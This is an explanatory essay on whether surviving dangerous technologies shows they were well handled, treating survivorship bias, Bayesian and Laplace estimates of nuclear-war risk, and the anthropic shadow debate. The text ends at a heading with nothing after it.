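# Is humanity's survival so far evidence that it handles dangerous technology well?

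## What is the argument from survival, and why might the record mislead?

The argument from survival starts from the fact that no technology has yet destroyed humanity or ended civilization. Several have looked capable of it, above all nuclear weapons, but also heavy industry and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. People who use the argument conclude that the risk was low, that people managed it well, or that it will be low next time. Most of them give the argument a sentence or two and leave out the steps, which are as follows.

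1. People have repeatedly developed technologies that could end civilization, or that informed observers believed could.
2. None of these technologies has done so.
3. If they had been very dangerous, or if people had handled them badly, at least one would probably have done so by now.
4. So the danger was small, or people handled it well.
5. The next dangerous technology resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
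6. So it will probably not end civilization either.

The main objection is that anyone who looks back over the record belongs to a civilization that still exists, so they would find step 2 true even if survival had been pure luck. Philosophers call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect, which arises when some outcomes leave fewer people, or nobody, to observe them.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on society and industry, makes a version of the argument in his 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He lists predicted catastrophes, beginning with the fear, common after the First World War, that ever stronger weapons would destroy civilization. The list continues through nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted for the 1970s, resource depletion, pollution and global warming, and ends with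 artificial intelligence. "So far, however, civilization has not been destroyed," he writes. He attributes the repeated alarms to a steady public demand for such stories, and estimates that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived within twenty or thirty years. He does not treat the record as decisive, and asks readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also accepts that industrial technology may destroy civilization at some point, and that its destructive power grows over time.

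Ryan Briggs's *The AI messiah* (2022), a post on a discussion forum for the effective altruism movement, drew on a much longer record by comparing warnings about AI with religious prophecy. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by the blogger behind Cold Button Issues, reports his argument that many people have predicted the end of the world, or its total upheaval by gods, and that as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. The blogger responds with the selection objection, that only people whose world did not end can count the failed predictions. Briggs replied in the comments that he agreed, though such reasoning unsettles him, and that his main claim had been that the two kinds of warning closely resemble each other.

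Both writers count predictions rather than dangers. A long run of failed predictions is evidence about the people who made them, and it bears on the safety of a reactor or a missile only if the people who warn about reactors and missiles reason the same way. The predictions also differ in how far events have tested them. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. The war came and cities were bombed, but civilization survived; Landau-Taylor puts the dead at about seven percent of Europe's population, close to the toll of the Thirty Years' War. The prediction that a large nuclear war would end civilization is untested, because no such war has happened. The years since 1945 therefore give some evidence of how likely such a war was, but almost none of what it would have done.

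### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Steps 4 and 6 contain three separate claims, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

Showing that the hazard was small requires evidence about the hazard itself. Landau-Taylor offers some for the "cobalt bomb", a weapon that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950 and that would spread long-lived radioactive fallout. He argues that weather scatters fallout so unevenly that covering the whole globe is practically impossible. This argument doesn't depend on our having survived, and because nobody ever built such a bomb, our survival adds no evidence for it.

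Showing that institutions managed a hazard well requires evidence that the danger would have been serious without them and that particular measures reduced it. Pollution is the best example in the Palladium essay. Engineers developed air scrubbers and clay-lined landfills, most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory during the 1970s, and the smog cleared. Investigators can compare the air before and after. The claim that institutions managed a hazard well competes with the claim that the hazard was small, since the smaller the danger was to begin with, the less there was to manage.

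The forecast that the next technology will be safe needs an argument for step 5, which is the hardest of the three to supply. The inference can fail even when the same agency is using the same machine. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Seals in such joints had eroded on earlier flights that landed safely. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that NASA had taken those flights as evidence of safety, although the design had never allowed for erosion. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where one safe shot is "little comfort for the next". The Los Angeles Times' *Panel May Urge Restructuring NASA Over 'Russian Roulette'* quotes him as saying that April, "An argument is always given that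 last time it worked." It also reports that engineers' concern about the effect of record cold on the seals never reached NASA's top managers. The earlier successful launches had been on warmer days. A new technology may differ from its predecessors much more than *Challenger*'s last launch differed from those.

### How survival changes a probability

The standard way to weigh such evidence is Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior for each rival hypothesis, the probability given to that hypothesis before considering the evidence. It multiplies each prior by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales all the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled results are the posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence.

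Suppose a technology has existed for decades without a catastrophe, and someone considers three explanations for this equally likely. The figures are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no catastrophe | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard was small | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| The hazard was serious and people managed it well | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 37.5% |
| The hazard was serious and people managed it badly | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |

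The products add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the last column. Survival lowers the probability of bad management modestly, from 33 to 25 percent, because a badly managed world would still have survived six times in ten.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For good against bad management, it is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the earlier odds of good against bad management by this ratio gives the odds after the evidence. A person who first thought bad management four times as likely as good would, after the same decades, still think it about 2.7 times as likely.

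The likelihood ratio between a small hazard and a well-managed one is exactly 1, so survival does not help distinguish them. Different figures would change this only if they made survival more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Crediting institutions requires other evidence, such as records of what they did.

### Wald's bombers

The table assumes that the observer could have seen either outcome. Survivorship bias arises when that assumption is false. It is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of mutual funds. Averaging the returns of the funds now on sale overstates the industry's performance because it leaves out the funds that did badly and closed.

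In the popular version of the classic case, American officers in 1943 examined bombers returning from Europe, found most of the bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and proposed to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back.

The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for the sources of this story and found few. Wald's memoranda survive, but they are highly technical and give no advice about armour. No sketch of a damaged plane in Wald's hand is known. Casselman conceded in a postscript that he had been too harsh, after a historian of statistics pointed him to a 1980 note by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed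 the most hits on returning planes. He also recalled that Wald assumed instead that hits fell evenly over the planes in combat, so the vulnerable parts would show fewer hits on the survivors. The evidence for the mistake and its correction is thus the recollection of a well-placed witness nearly four decades later, and the dramatic exchange with the officers has no source.

The memoranda do show how the correction works. One of them, in Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), contains a hypothetical raid by 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 unhit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose that earlier hits do not weaken it. A plane that takes *j* hits then survives with probability *q* multiplied by itself *j* times. Write *a*₁ for the share of all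 400 planes that came back with one hit, *a*₂ for the share with two, and so on. Dividing each share by the matching chance of survival recovers the share of planes that took that many hits, including those that went down. If enemy fire caused every loss, these recovered shares must add up to the proportion of planes hit at all, which is 1 − *a*₀, or 0.4:

*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + *a*₄/*q*⁴ = 0.4

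The solution is *q* = 0.85. Wald then estimated the chance of surviving a hit to each part of the plane by dividing the part's share of hits on returning planes by its share of surface area and multiplying by 0.85. The engines made up 26.9 percent of the surface and took 19.3 percent of the hits, or 39 out of 202, which gives a survival chance of 0.61. The fuselage made up 34.6 percent of the surface and took 38.6 percent of the hits, or 78, which gives 0.95. An officer who counted holes would have found twice as many in the fuselage as in the engines, even though a hit to the fuselage brought the plane down only about one time in twenty, compared with about two times in five for the engines.

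Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. The method requires knowing how many planes set out and where hits fall before any planes are lost, and neither can be learned from the returning planes alone. Wald worked out where hits fall from the surface areas of the plane's parts, and suggested that firing dummy bullets could also establish it. He showed why this information is needed. If every hit on the returning planes were in one area, either the enemy never hit the other area or every hit there was fatal, and the damage on the returning planes would be the same in both cases.

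We lack both facts for civilizations. We know of only one technological civilization, we don't know how many others arose, and we can't rerun the twentieth century to see how else it might have gone. The bomber case is good evidence that a filter can reverse the meaning of a record, but it offers no ready method for correcting humanity's.

### Three filters on the technological record

The word "filter" covers three different things here, and they distort the record to different degrees.

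A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will find only technologies that humanity survived. The Cold Button Issues blogger takes this point to its extreme: "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." On this objection, the third column of the table should give the chance that a person looking back will *see* no catastrophe. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, that chance is 1 in every row, so all the likelihood ratios become 1, the posteriors equal the priors, and survival is no evidence of how well humanity handles dangerous technology. Whether the figures can be replaced in this way is disputed, in a debate over what is called the anthropic shadow. One commenter on the blogger's post argued at some length that they can't be.

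Disasters short of extinction would leave fewer observers. A war or pandemic that killed half of humanity would dominate the survivors' memory, and they could see that their record was bad, so the lack of any such event in our own record is informative. Any remaining distortion arises because histories with a disaster of this size have fewer people afterwards than histories without one. Most of the harms that people fear from technology are this size or smaller.

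The remaining filter is people's choices about what to write down, keep, declassify, remember and cite, rather than death. Wald's memoranda are an example. According to Casselman, Wallis gathered up loose papers when the research group closed its office in 1946, and around 1980 he found them in a box while moving house. He gave the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who read everything in it and kept only the items by Wald. Most of the other material on wartime statistics in the box is presumably lost. Records of technological accidents depend on similar choices, and governments and companies often have reasons to keep accidents quiet. Secrecy makes a record look cleaner than it was, while the public's taste for dramatic stories can make it look worse, so this filter can bias the record either way. It is the only one of the three that archivists and investigators can partly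 undo.

The choice of examples can also mislead. Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, lists the scenarios that frightened the general public and notes that others, such as bioengineered pandemics, never did. His list can show that popular fears make poor forecasts, but it isn't a sample of dangerous technologies, and it leaves out any harm that arrived without a popular panic beforehand. It also includes some dangers that receded after people acted on the warnings. For example, manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, and the feared damage did not follow. A list of apocalypses that failed to happen doesn't distinguish such cases from false alarms. Telling them apart requires an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

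## How much could decades without disaster show, even with no selection effect?

Nuclear war suits this question well because the danger has a clear starting date and nobody would overlook the event. American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. We can treat each of those years as a separate trial with the same annual risk, *p*, of a nuclear war between states, and assume that people would have been here to look back whatever happened. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all 81 is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

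| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.99% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%. At that risk, the chance of avoiding disaster for so long would be about one in five thousand. The chance would be more than 2,000 times as high if the annual risk were 1%.

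The record is much less useful for distinguishing the smallest risks in the table. The likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1% is only 2.1, so a person who began by thinking 1% ten times as likely as 0.1% would still think it almost five times as likely. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 years of peace. In *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2017 paper for the US Air War College, Steward concluded that the historical data cannot distinguish one nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000. The calculation supports his conclusion, since 81 years without nuclear war favour the lower rate by a factor of only 2.2.

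High estimates are therefore much easier to test than low ones. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* collects published estimates of several nuclear dangers. One is by the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the risk of terrorists detonating a nuclear bomb in an American or European city at 10 to 20% a year. No such attack has happened in the 19 years since. The chance of that was about 14% if the risk was 10% a year, and 1.4% if it was 20%. The same 19 years provide almost no test of an estimate of 0.1% a year.

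### An upper bound

When an event has never happened, statisticians often ask how high the risk could have been before the record became surprising. With the usual threshold of 5%, the highest annual risk *p* over 81 years without disaster satisfies (1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% per year. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 3.7%.

If the risk of nuclear war were constant and above 3.6% a year, a record this long without one would have had less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. This doesn't mean the risk is below 3.6% with 95% probability, because that claim needs a prior. The bound is also little comfort, because a risk of 3.6% a year would make a nuclear war within a century about 97% likely.

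Some alarming expert estimates are consistent with this record. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar published a survey that asked how likely an attack involving a nuclear explosion was anywhere in the world within ten years. Scouras reports that the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 29%. If the risk is the same each year, that mean is equivalent to 3.4% a year, which 81 years without such an attack do not quite rule out.

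### Laplace's rule, and what it borrows from the prior

The traditional way to get an estimate, rather than a bound, from a record with no events is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After *s* events in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance of an event in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no wars in 81 years, the chance of one in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

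The rule follows from Bayesian updating with a particular prior, one that treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Updating on 81 quiet years multiplies this flat prior by (1 − *p*)⁸¹, and the estimate is the average of *p* under the result:

∫*p*(1 − *p*)⁸¹d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)⁸¹d*p* = 1/(82 × 83) ÷ 1/82 = 1/83

The prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without. The 1 in the numerator is the imaginary war, so the estimate is above zero only because of the prior.

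The flat prior is hard to defend for nuclear war. Before any evidence, it gives even odds of a war in the first year, and it treats an annual risk between 90 and 91% as no less plausible than one between 0 and 1%. Statisticians often use another prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It gives an annual risk of 0.6% from the same record. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude might spread belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between one in 10,000 and one in ten, and would now estimate about 0.3%. Across the three priors, the highest estimate from the same 81 years is four times the lowest.

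Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), counted the war of 1945 and got one nuclear war in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. She distrusted the figure, mainly because the United States was the only country with the weapons in 1945 and had no retaliation to fear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that Japan did not know the bomb existed, so the threat of it could not have coerced Japan into surrender. These are good reasons to leave 1945 out of a forecast about countries that can retaliate, but without it the count is zero and the estimate again depends on the prior.

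### One percent a year over a century

At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long argued for formal risk analysis of nuclear deterrence, notes that at this rate a child born today would have a less than even chance of living out their life without a nuclear war. He would accept a failure rate of one in 100 million a year, which is comparable to the risk from an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. He argues that the plausible range is so wide that even an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude would be useful.

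The 63% holds only if the risk is known to be a constant 1%. Most people who say "1%" are unsure and are giving their average guess, which they would lower if decades passed peacefully. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the difference this makes. A fixed risk of 5% a year gives a 99.4% chance of war within a century. A forecaster who starts at 5% but lowers the estimate as quiet years go by should put that chance at 83%. With inputs that the post's author considers more realistic, the chance is 76% with a fixed risk and 57% with revision.

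Laplace's rule gives a similar gap. Compounding an annual risk of 1/83 for a hundred years yields a 70% chance of war. But under the rule, the annual risk falls to 1/84 after one more quiet year, then 1/85, and so on. The chance of a hundred more quiet years is therefore 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182, which cancels to 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of war is 55%. Uncertainty about the risk lowers the long-run chance of war, but war remains more likely than not.

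### The years were not alike

The reasoning so far assumes that the risk was the same in 1950, 1962 and 2020. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how much changed over that period. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States fitted locking devices to its nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock because of a series of accidents in the 1960s. As the Soviet Union and its alliance in Eastern Europe fell apart, both sides withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons. Other changes probably raised the risk. India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, relies on radar to warn it of an attack and has fewer independent checks than the United States.

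The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, listed twelve well-documented episodes between 1948 and 1973 in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. He counted, for example, cases where a senior figure advocated their use at a high-level meeting or ordered nuclear forces onto higher alert during a crisis. Some of this clustering may come from secrecy, since governments hide such episodes and the files on recent ones are more likely to be closed. If the clustering is even partly real, the risk was concentrated in the first third of the record.

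If risk varies greatly from year to year, the average may describe none of the years well. President Kennedy later said that during the missile crisis he had put the odds of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even. (He did not specify nuclear war, though Scouras thinks escalation would have been likely.) Suppose the risk of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be 62%, higher than with a constant annual risk of 1%. The average annual risk would be 0.5%, about five times too high for the ordinary years and some 65 times too low for 1962. The 3.6% bound doesn't limit the risk in any single year either. By the same 5% standard, one year could have carried a risk of 95% if all the others had carried none.

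Survival also can't settle how dangerous the year of the Cuban missile crisis was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war in the crisis at no more than one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome favours his figure over one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's range, by only 1.5 to 1. Measures of danger from the time don't help much either. Scouras points out that the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show its view of the nuclear threat, indicated a falling risk when the crisis came.

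Keeping only the years that resemble the present leaves less evidence. Counting from the Soviet collapse in 1991 gives 35 trials, which raises the upper bound to 8.2%, and Laplace's rule puts the estimate at 1/37, or 2.7%. A forecaster has to choose between a long record of doubtful relevance and a short one that rules out very little.

The years aren't independent trials either. Neighbouring years share leaders, weapons and quarrels, so a run of peaceful ones is weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. One year's events also change the next year's risk, as when the Cuban missile crisis led to the Washington–Moscow hotline. Using one nuclear weapon would change the chance of a second use, which is why Scouras thinks the likelihood of nuclear attacks shouldn't be expressed as a frequency.

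The long quiet after 1945 is weak evidence that people have become better at avoiding large wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compared the record of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which the rate of new wars never changed. In the real record, five or fewer large wars began in the 64 years from 1940, and most of the simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years. This result doesn't show that the rate was constant, because a real improvement would be hard to detect from so short a lull.

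### Published estimates and their critics

Few analysts rely only on the base rate, the frequency of an event in the past. Rodriguez combined hers with expert surveys, forecasts and a study built from near misses. She estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%, and warned that both figures were "deceptively precise". Her inputs for the US–Russian war ranged from 0.01% to 0.9% a year. In an illustration, Steward also got 1% a year by multiplying a one-in-twenty annual chance of a nuclear crisis by an assumed one-in-five chance that a crisis becomes a war.

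Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary written during the war in Ukraine, argues that nuclear weapons have been used too rarely to support a base rate. It also sees little value in subjective probabilities, because nobody can settle which of two people with different estimates is right, and it recommends that analysts make relative claims such as "more than yesterday" instead. The National Academies agree that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, but they think risk analysis can still help with narrower questions, such as how reliable a detector is.

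These criticisms are fair if 1.2% is treated as a measurement of the risk. They weaken the upper bound less, because it doesn't require an estimate of the true rate. The bound shows only that a high average risk is hard to reconcile with 81 years without disaster, and it gives little information about the risk next year.

Forecasters with good records elsewhere have the same problem, because they have no run of nuclear wars and near misses on which to calibrate themselves. The Carnegie Endowment cites eight such forecasters who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest. Agreement would not be very reassuring either, because people who independently say "about 1% a year" may simply be choosing the same small round number. Scouras noticed that subjective estimates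 of nuclear risk tend to gather at 1% or at 50%, and he took this as a sign of how coarse human intuition is on the question.

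## Does a catastrophe that would leave no observers distort the record?

The calculations for nuclear war assumed that people would have been here to look back whatever happened. That assumption fails for a catastrophe that ends human life or stops it from evolving, because no one would be here to find its traces. Philosophers call such undiscoverable catastrophes the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" means concerning what follows from the existence of observers). Several researchers have argued that the shadow leads us to underestimate risks when we infer them from the past.

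The argument that our own survival distorts the record of past catastrophes was developed for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose traces go back millions of years. If it is sound, it should hold for technology too.

### The model and its factor of 5.5

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) gave a formula for the effect in an argument about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis think complex life is rare, partly because Earth's catastrophes were so finely balanced, severe enough to clear room for new species but never enough to end complex life. Ćirković replied that observers on any planet would find a history that had let them evolve, so our history is a poor guide to what is normal.

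His example is a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. People can be alive at the end of the period in two ways. Either no eruption happened, which has probability 1 − *P*, or one happened and humanity survived, which has probability *PQ*. The chance that the survivors have an eruption in their past is therefore

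*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is lower than *P* whenever an eruption can be fatal.

Ćirković took a period of a million years and set *P*, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and *Q*, the chance that humanity survives one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and everyone on them would live. The other 500 would have an eruption, which would kill everyone on 450 planets and leave survivors on 50. That makes 550 planets with people on them, and 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

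Ćirković called this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it simplifies to (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. If humanity survived half of all eruptions instead of a tenth, the ratio would be 1.5, and if it survived one in a hundred, the ratio would be 50.5. For rare events, the ratio approaches 1/*Q*. A rare hazard that kills everyone nine times out of ten would therefore appear in survivors' records about a tenth as often as it happens.

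Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, repeated the example and took it to mean that the "actual probability" of the eruption is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". This factor grows without limit as *Q*, the chance that humanity survives the eruption, falls to zero. They concluded that the historical record is worthless for estimating the risk of an event that nobody could survive.

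Ćirković and colleagues expected the bias for any hazard that meets three conditions: it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and scientists estimate that frequency mainly from traces on Earth. One of their examples is asteroid impacts. Few known craters are both large and recent, but the researchers argued that this doesn't show that giant impacts are very unlikely, since people could not have evolved soon after one. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly and see how often stars explode in other galaxies.

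Ćirković and colleagues also applied the argument to the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that colliders would not trigger a vacuum transition, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. They reasoned that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at far higher energies than any collider could reach, without causing one. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this "should provide us no comfort", because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. They criticised a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider for the same reason.

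### Estimates designed to avoid the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence unaffected by the shadow. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not seem to rule out the possibility that catastrophes sterilize a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been extremely lucky.

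For most of the disasters they considered, it is enough to look at other objects in space. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. A vacuum transition is harder to study because its edge travels at the speed of light, so observers could not see it before it killed them.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date the Earth formed. If a region of space has a constant risk of destruction, with an average wait of *τ* years, the chance that it is still intact after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*), which falls quickly over time if *τ* is small. If *τ* were small, planets that formed early would be much more likely to produce observers before being destroyed, so most observers would live on early planets. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

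Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by the chance of surviving that long, then calculated how likely observers would be to find themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. They ruled out an average wait for a catastrophe shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and shorter than 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. An earlier safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had estimated that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this estimate with their own limit and put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

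Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead used the age of *Homo sapiens*, which they cautiously took to be 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). They compared each possible rate with a very low one, one in 100 million a year. Surviving 200,000 years is ten times less probable at a rate of one in 87,000 than at the low rate, and a million times less probable at one in 14,000. They called natural extinction rates above one in 14,000 almost impossible and those above one in 87,000 unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowered the one in 87,000 bound to one in 870,000.

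They then asked whether the shadow undermined these limits. A species has to develop something like science before it can work out its own age, so perhaps only old species make this calculation. They tested four models of how long that development takes.

In the simplest model, a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, turns early humans into observers. Even if the expected wait for this event was billions of years, the limits on the extinction rate moved by less than a factor of two. This is because when extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers must have done so quickly, so they would have a short history. At an extinction rate of one in a thousand a year, a typical species of observers would be about a thousand years old. Ours is at least 200 times as old.

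The bias was severe only in models that made early development almost impossible. In the extreme case, every species needs a fixed time to become observers. If that time is close to 200,000 years, humanity's survival for that long gives no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in hundreds of millions, and they saw no reason to allow such luck in survival while ruling out similar luck in development. They also pointed to advanced tools and artwork in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their limits on the human extinction rate agreed with the rates for other mammals, which are much less biased because another species' survival has little to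 do with whether people are here to study it.

Both teams assumed that existing observers can't simply count their own survival as evidence.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argued that they can. He agrees that nobody could discover a past catastrophe that ended all life. He denies that this matters for estimating risk, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it makes no difference whether they could easily have had other evidence. He makes three claims about events that might end all life but also might not:

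- (A) The long survival of life is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the frequency of past events is evidence that the true rate is higher than that frequency.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

Thomas thinks earlier writers concentrated on (B) and neglected (A). To show that the effects cancel, he starts with the case of an ordinary coin and changes one feature at a time until he reaches the case of a person whose existence depends on a run of harmless eruptions.

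Jacob wants to know how often his coin lands heads. He flips it many times and should end up confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observed. In *Barking Dog*, his dog watches, and each time the coin lands heads, the dog has a known chance *Q* of staying silent. It happens never to bark. Heads stands for an eruption, and a bark for an eruption that kills everyone. The silence doesn't affect Jacob's estimate. If the coin landed heads three times, the chance of silence after all three was *Q* × *Q* × *Q* whatever the coin's bias, so the silence isn't evidence for one bias over another.

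In *The Martians*, the eruptions happen on Earth, and an observer named Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She learns how often eruptions have occurred on Earth and that none was fatal. Unlike in the dog case, a fatal eruption would reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas sees no reason for Jill to reason differently from Jacob. He argues that people estimate ordinary chances all the time without first asking how the outcome might change the size of the population. He expects this step to be controversial, since theories of how to reason from one's own existence disagree about it.

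In *Supervolcano*, Jack lives on Earth at the same time as Jill. A fatal eruption in the Earth's past would have prevented his existence, so he could never have discovered one, whereas Jill could have. Yet they can know all the same history, including how often eruptions happened and that they both exist. The main thing they can't share is that he is Jack and she is Jill. Whatever the true rate of eruptions, two people fit this shared knowledge, and each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no further evidence about the rate, so he should trust the observed frequency if Jill should.

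### One eruption in eleven periods

Using the original example's numbers, suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which humanity survived. The observed frequency is 1/11, exactly what the 2010 model predicts survivors would see if the true chance, *P*, were 1/2. On the shadow view, they should suspect that the true chance is 5.5 times the observed frequency.

The table compares a million Earths where *P* is 1/11 with a million where it is 1/2. In both cases *Q* is 0.1.

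| | *P* = 1/11 | *P* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earths where people survive all 11 periods | 391,000 | 1,393 |
| Earths where people survive and find exactly one eruption | 38,554 | 537 |
| Share of surviving Earths with exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 38.6% |

The bottom row shows the shadow effect, because among surviving Earths a record with one eruption is about 3.9 times as common when *P* is 1/2 as when it is 1/11. But the top row shows that survival itself is about 281 times as likely when *P* is 1/11. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives about 72, which is also the ratio between the two figures in the middle row. People with this record should therefore shift strongly towards the lower value of *P*.

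This ratio does not depend on how deadly eruptions are. The probability of surviving 11 periods with exactly one eruption is

11 × *PQ* × (1 − *P*)¹⁰

*Q* appears once, as a multiplier, so it cancels in any comparison between two values of *P*. If humanity survived only one eruption in a hundred, both figures in the middle row would be ten times smaller, but the ratio would still be 72, as it would if eruptions were harmless. A longer record at the same frequency is stronger evidence for the lower chance. Two survived eruptions in 22 periods favour 1/11 over 1/2 by about 5,150 to 1.

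If every eruption is fatal, *Q* is zero and the survivors find no eruptions. The probability of finding none over 11 periods is (1 − *P*)¹¹, the same as the chance that a coin with probability *P* of heads never lands heads in 11 flips. Ćirković and colleagues said that people should have no confidence in the record in this case. Thomas replies that anyone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should be confident that heads is very unlikely. An estimate of zero will probably be too low, but only because the true chance can't be lower than zero. The same problem arises with any event that has never happened, whether or not it would kill the observer.

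The general formula in the 2010 paper gives the same result. For a run of *N* possible disasters, of which *k* happened and humanity survived them all, the formula multiplies a term for how often disasters occur by a term for how deadly they are. The frequency term is the standard one for *k* heads in *N* coin flips. The paper's prediction that survivors would show a strongly biased distribution of these risks is correct, because most survivors live in the safer worlds. A survivor therefore has reason to think their own world is probably one of them.

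### Why Thomas calls it base-rate neglect

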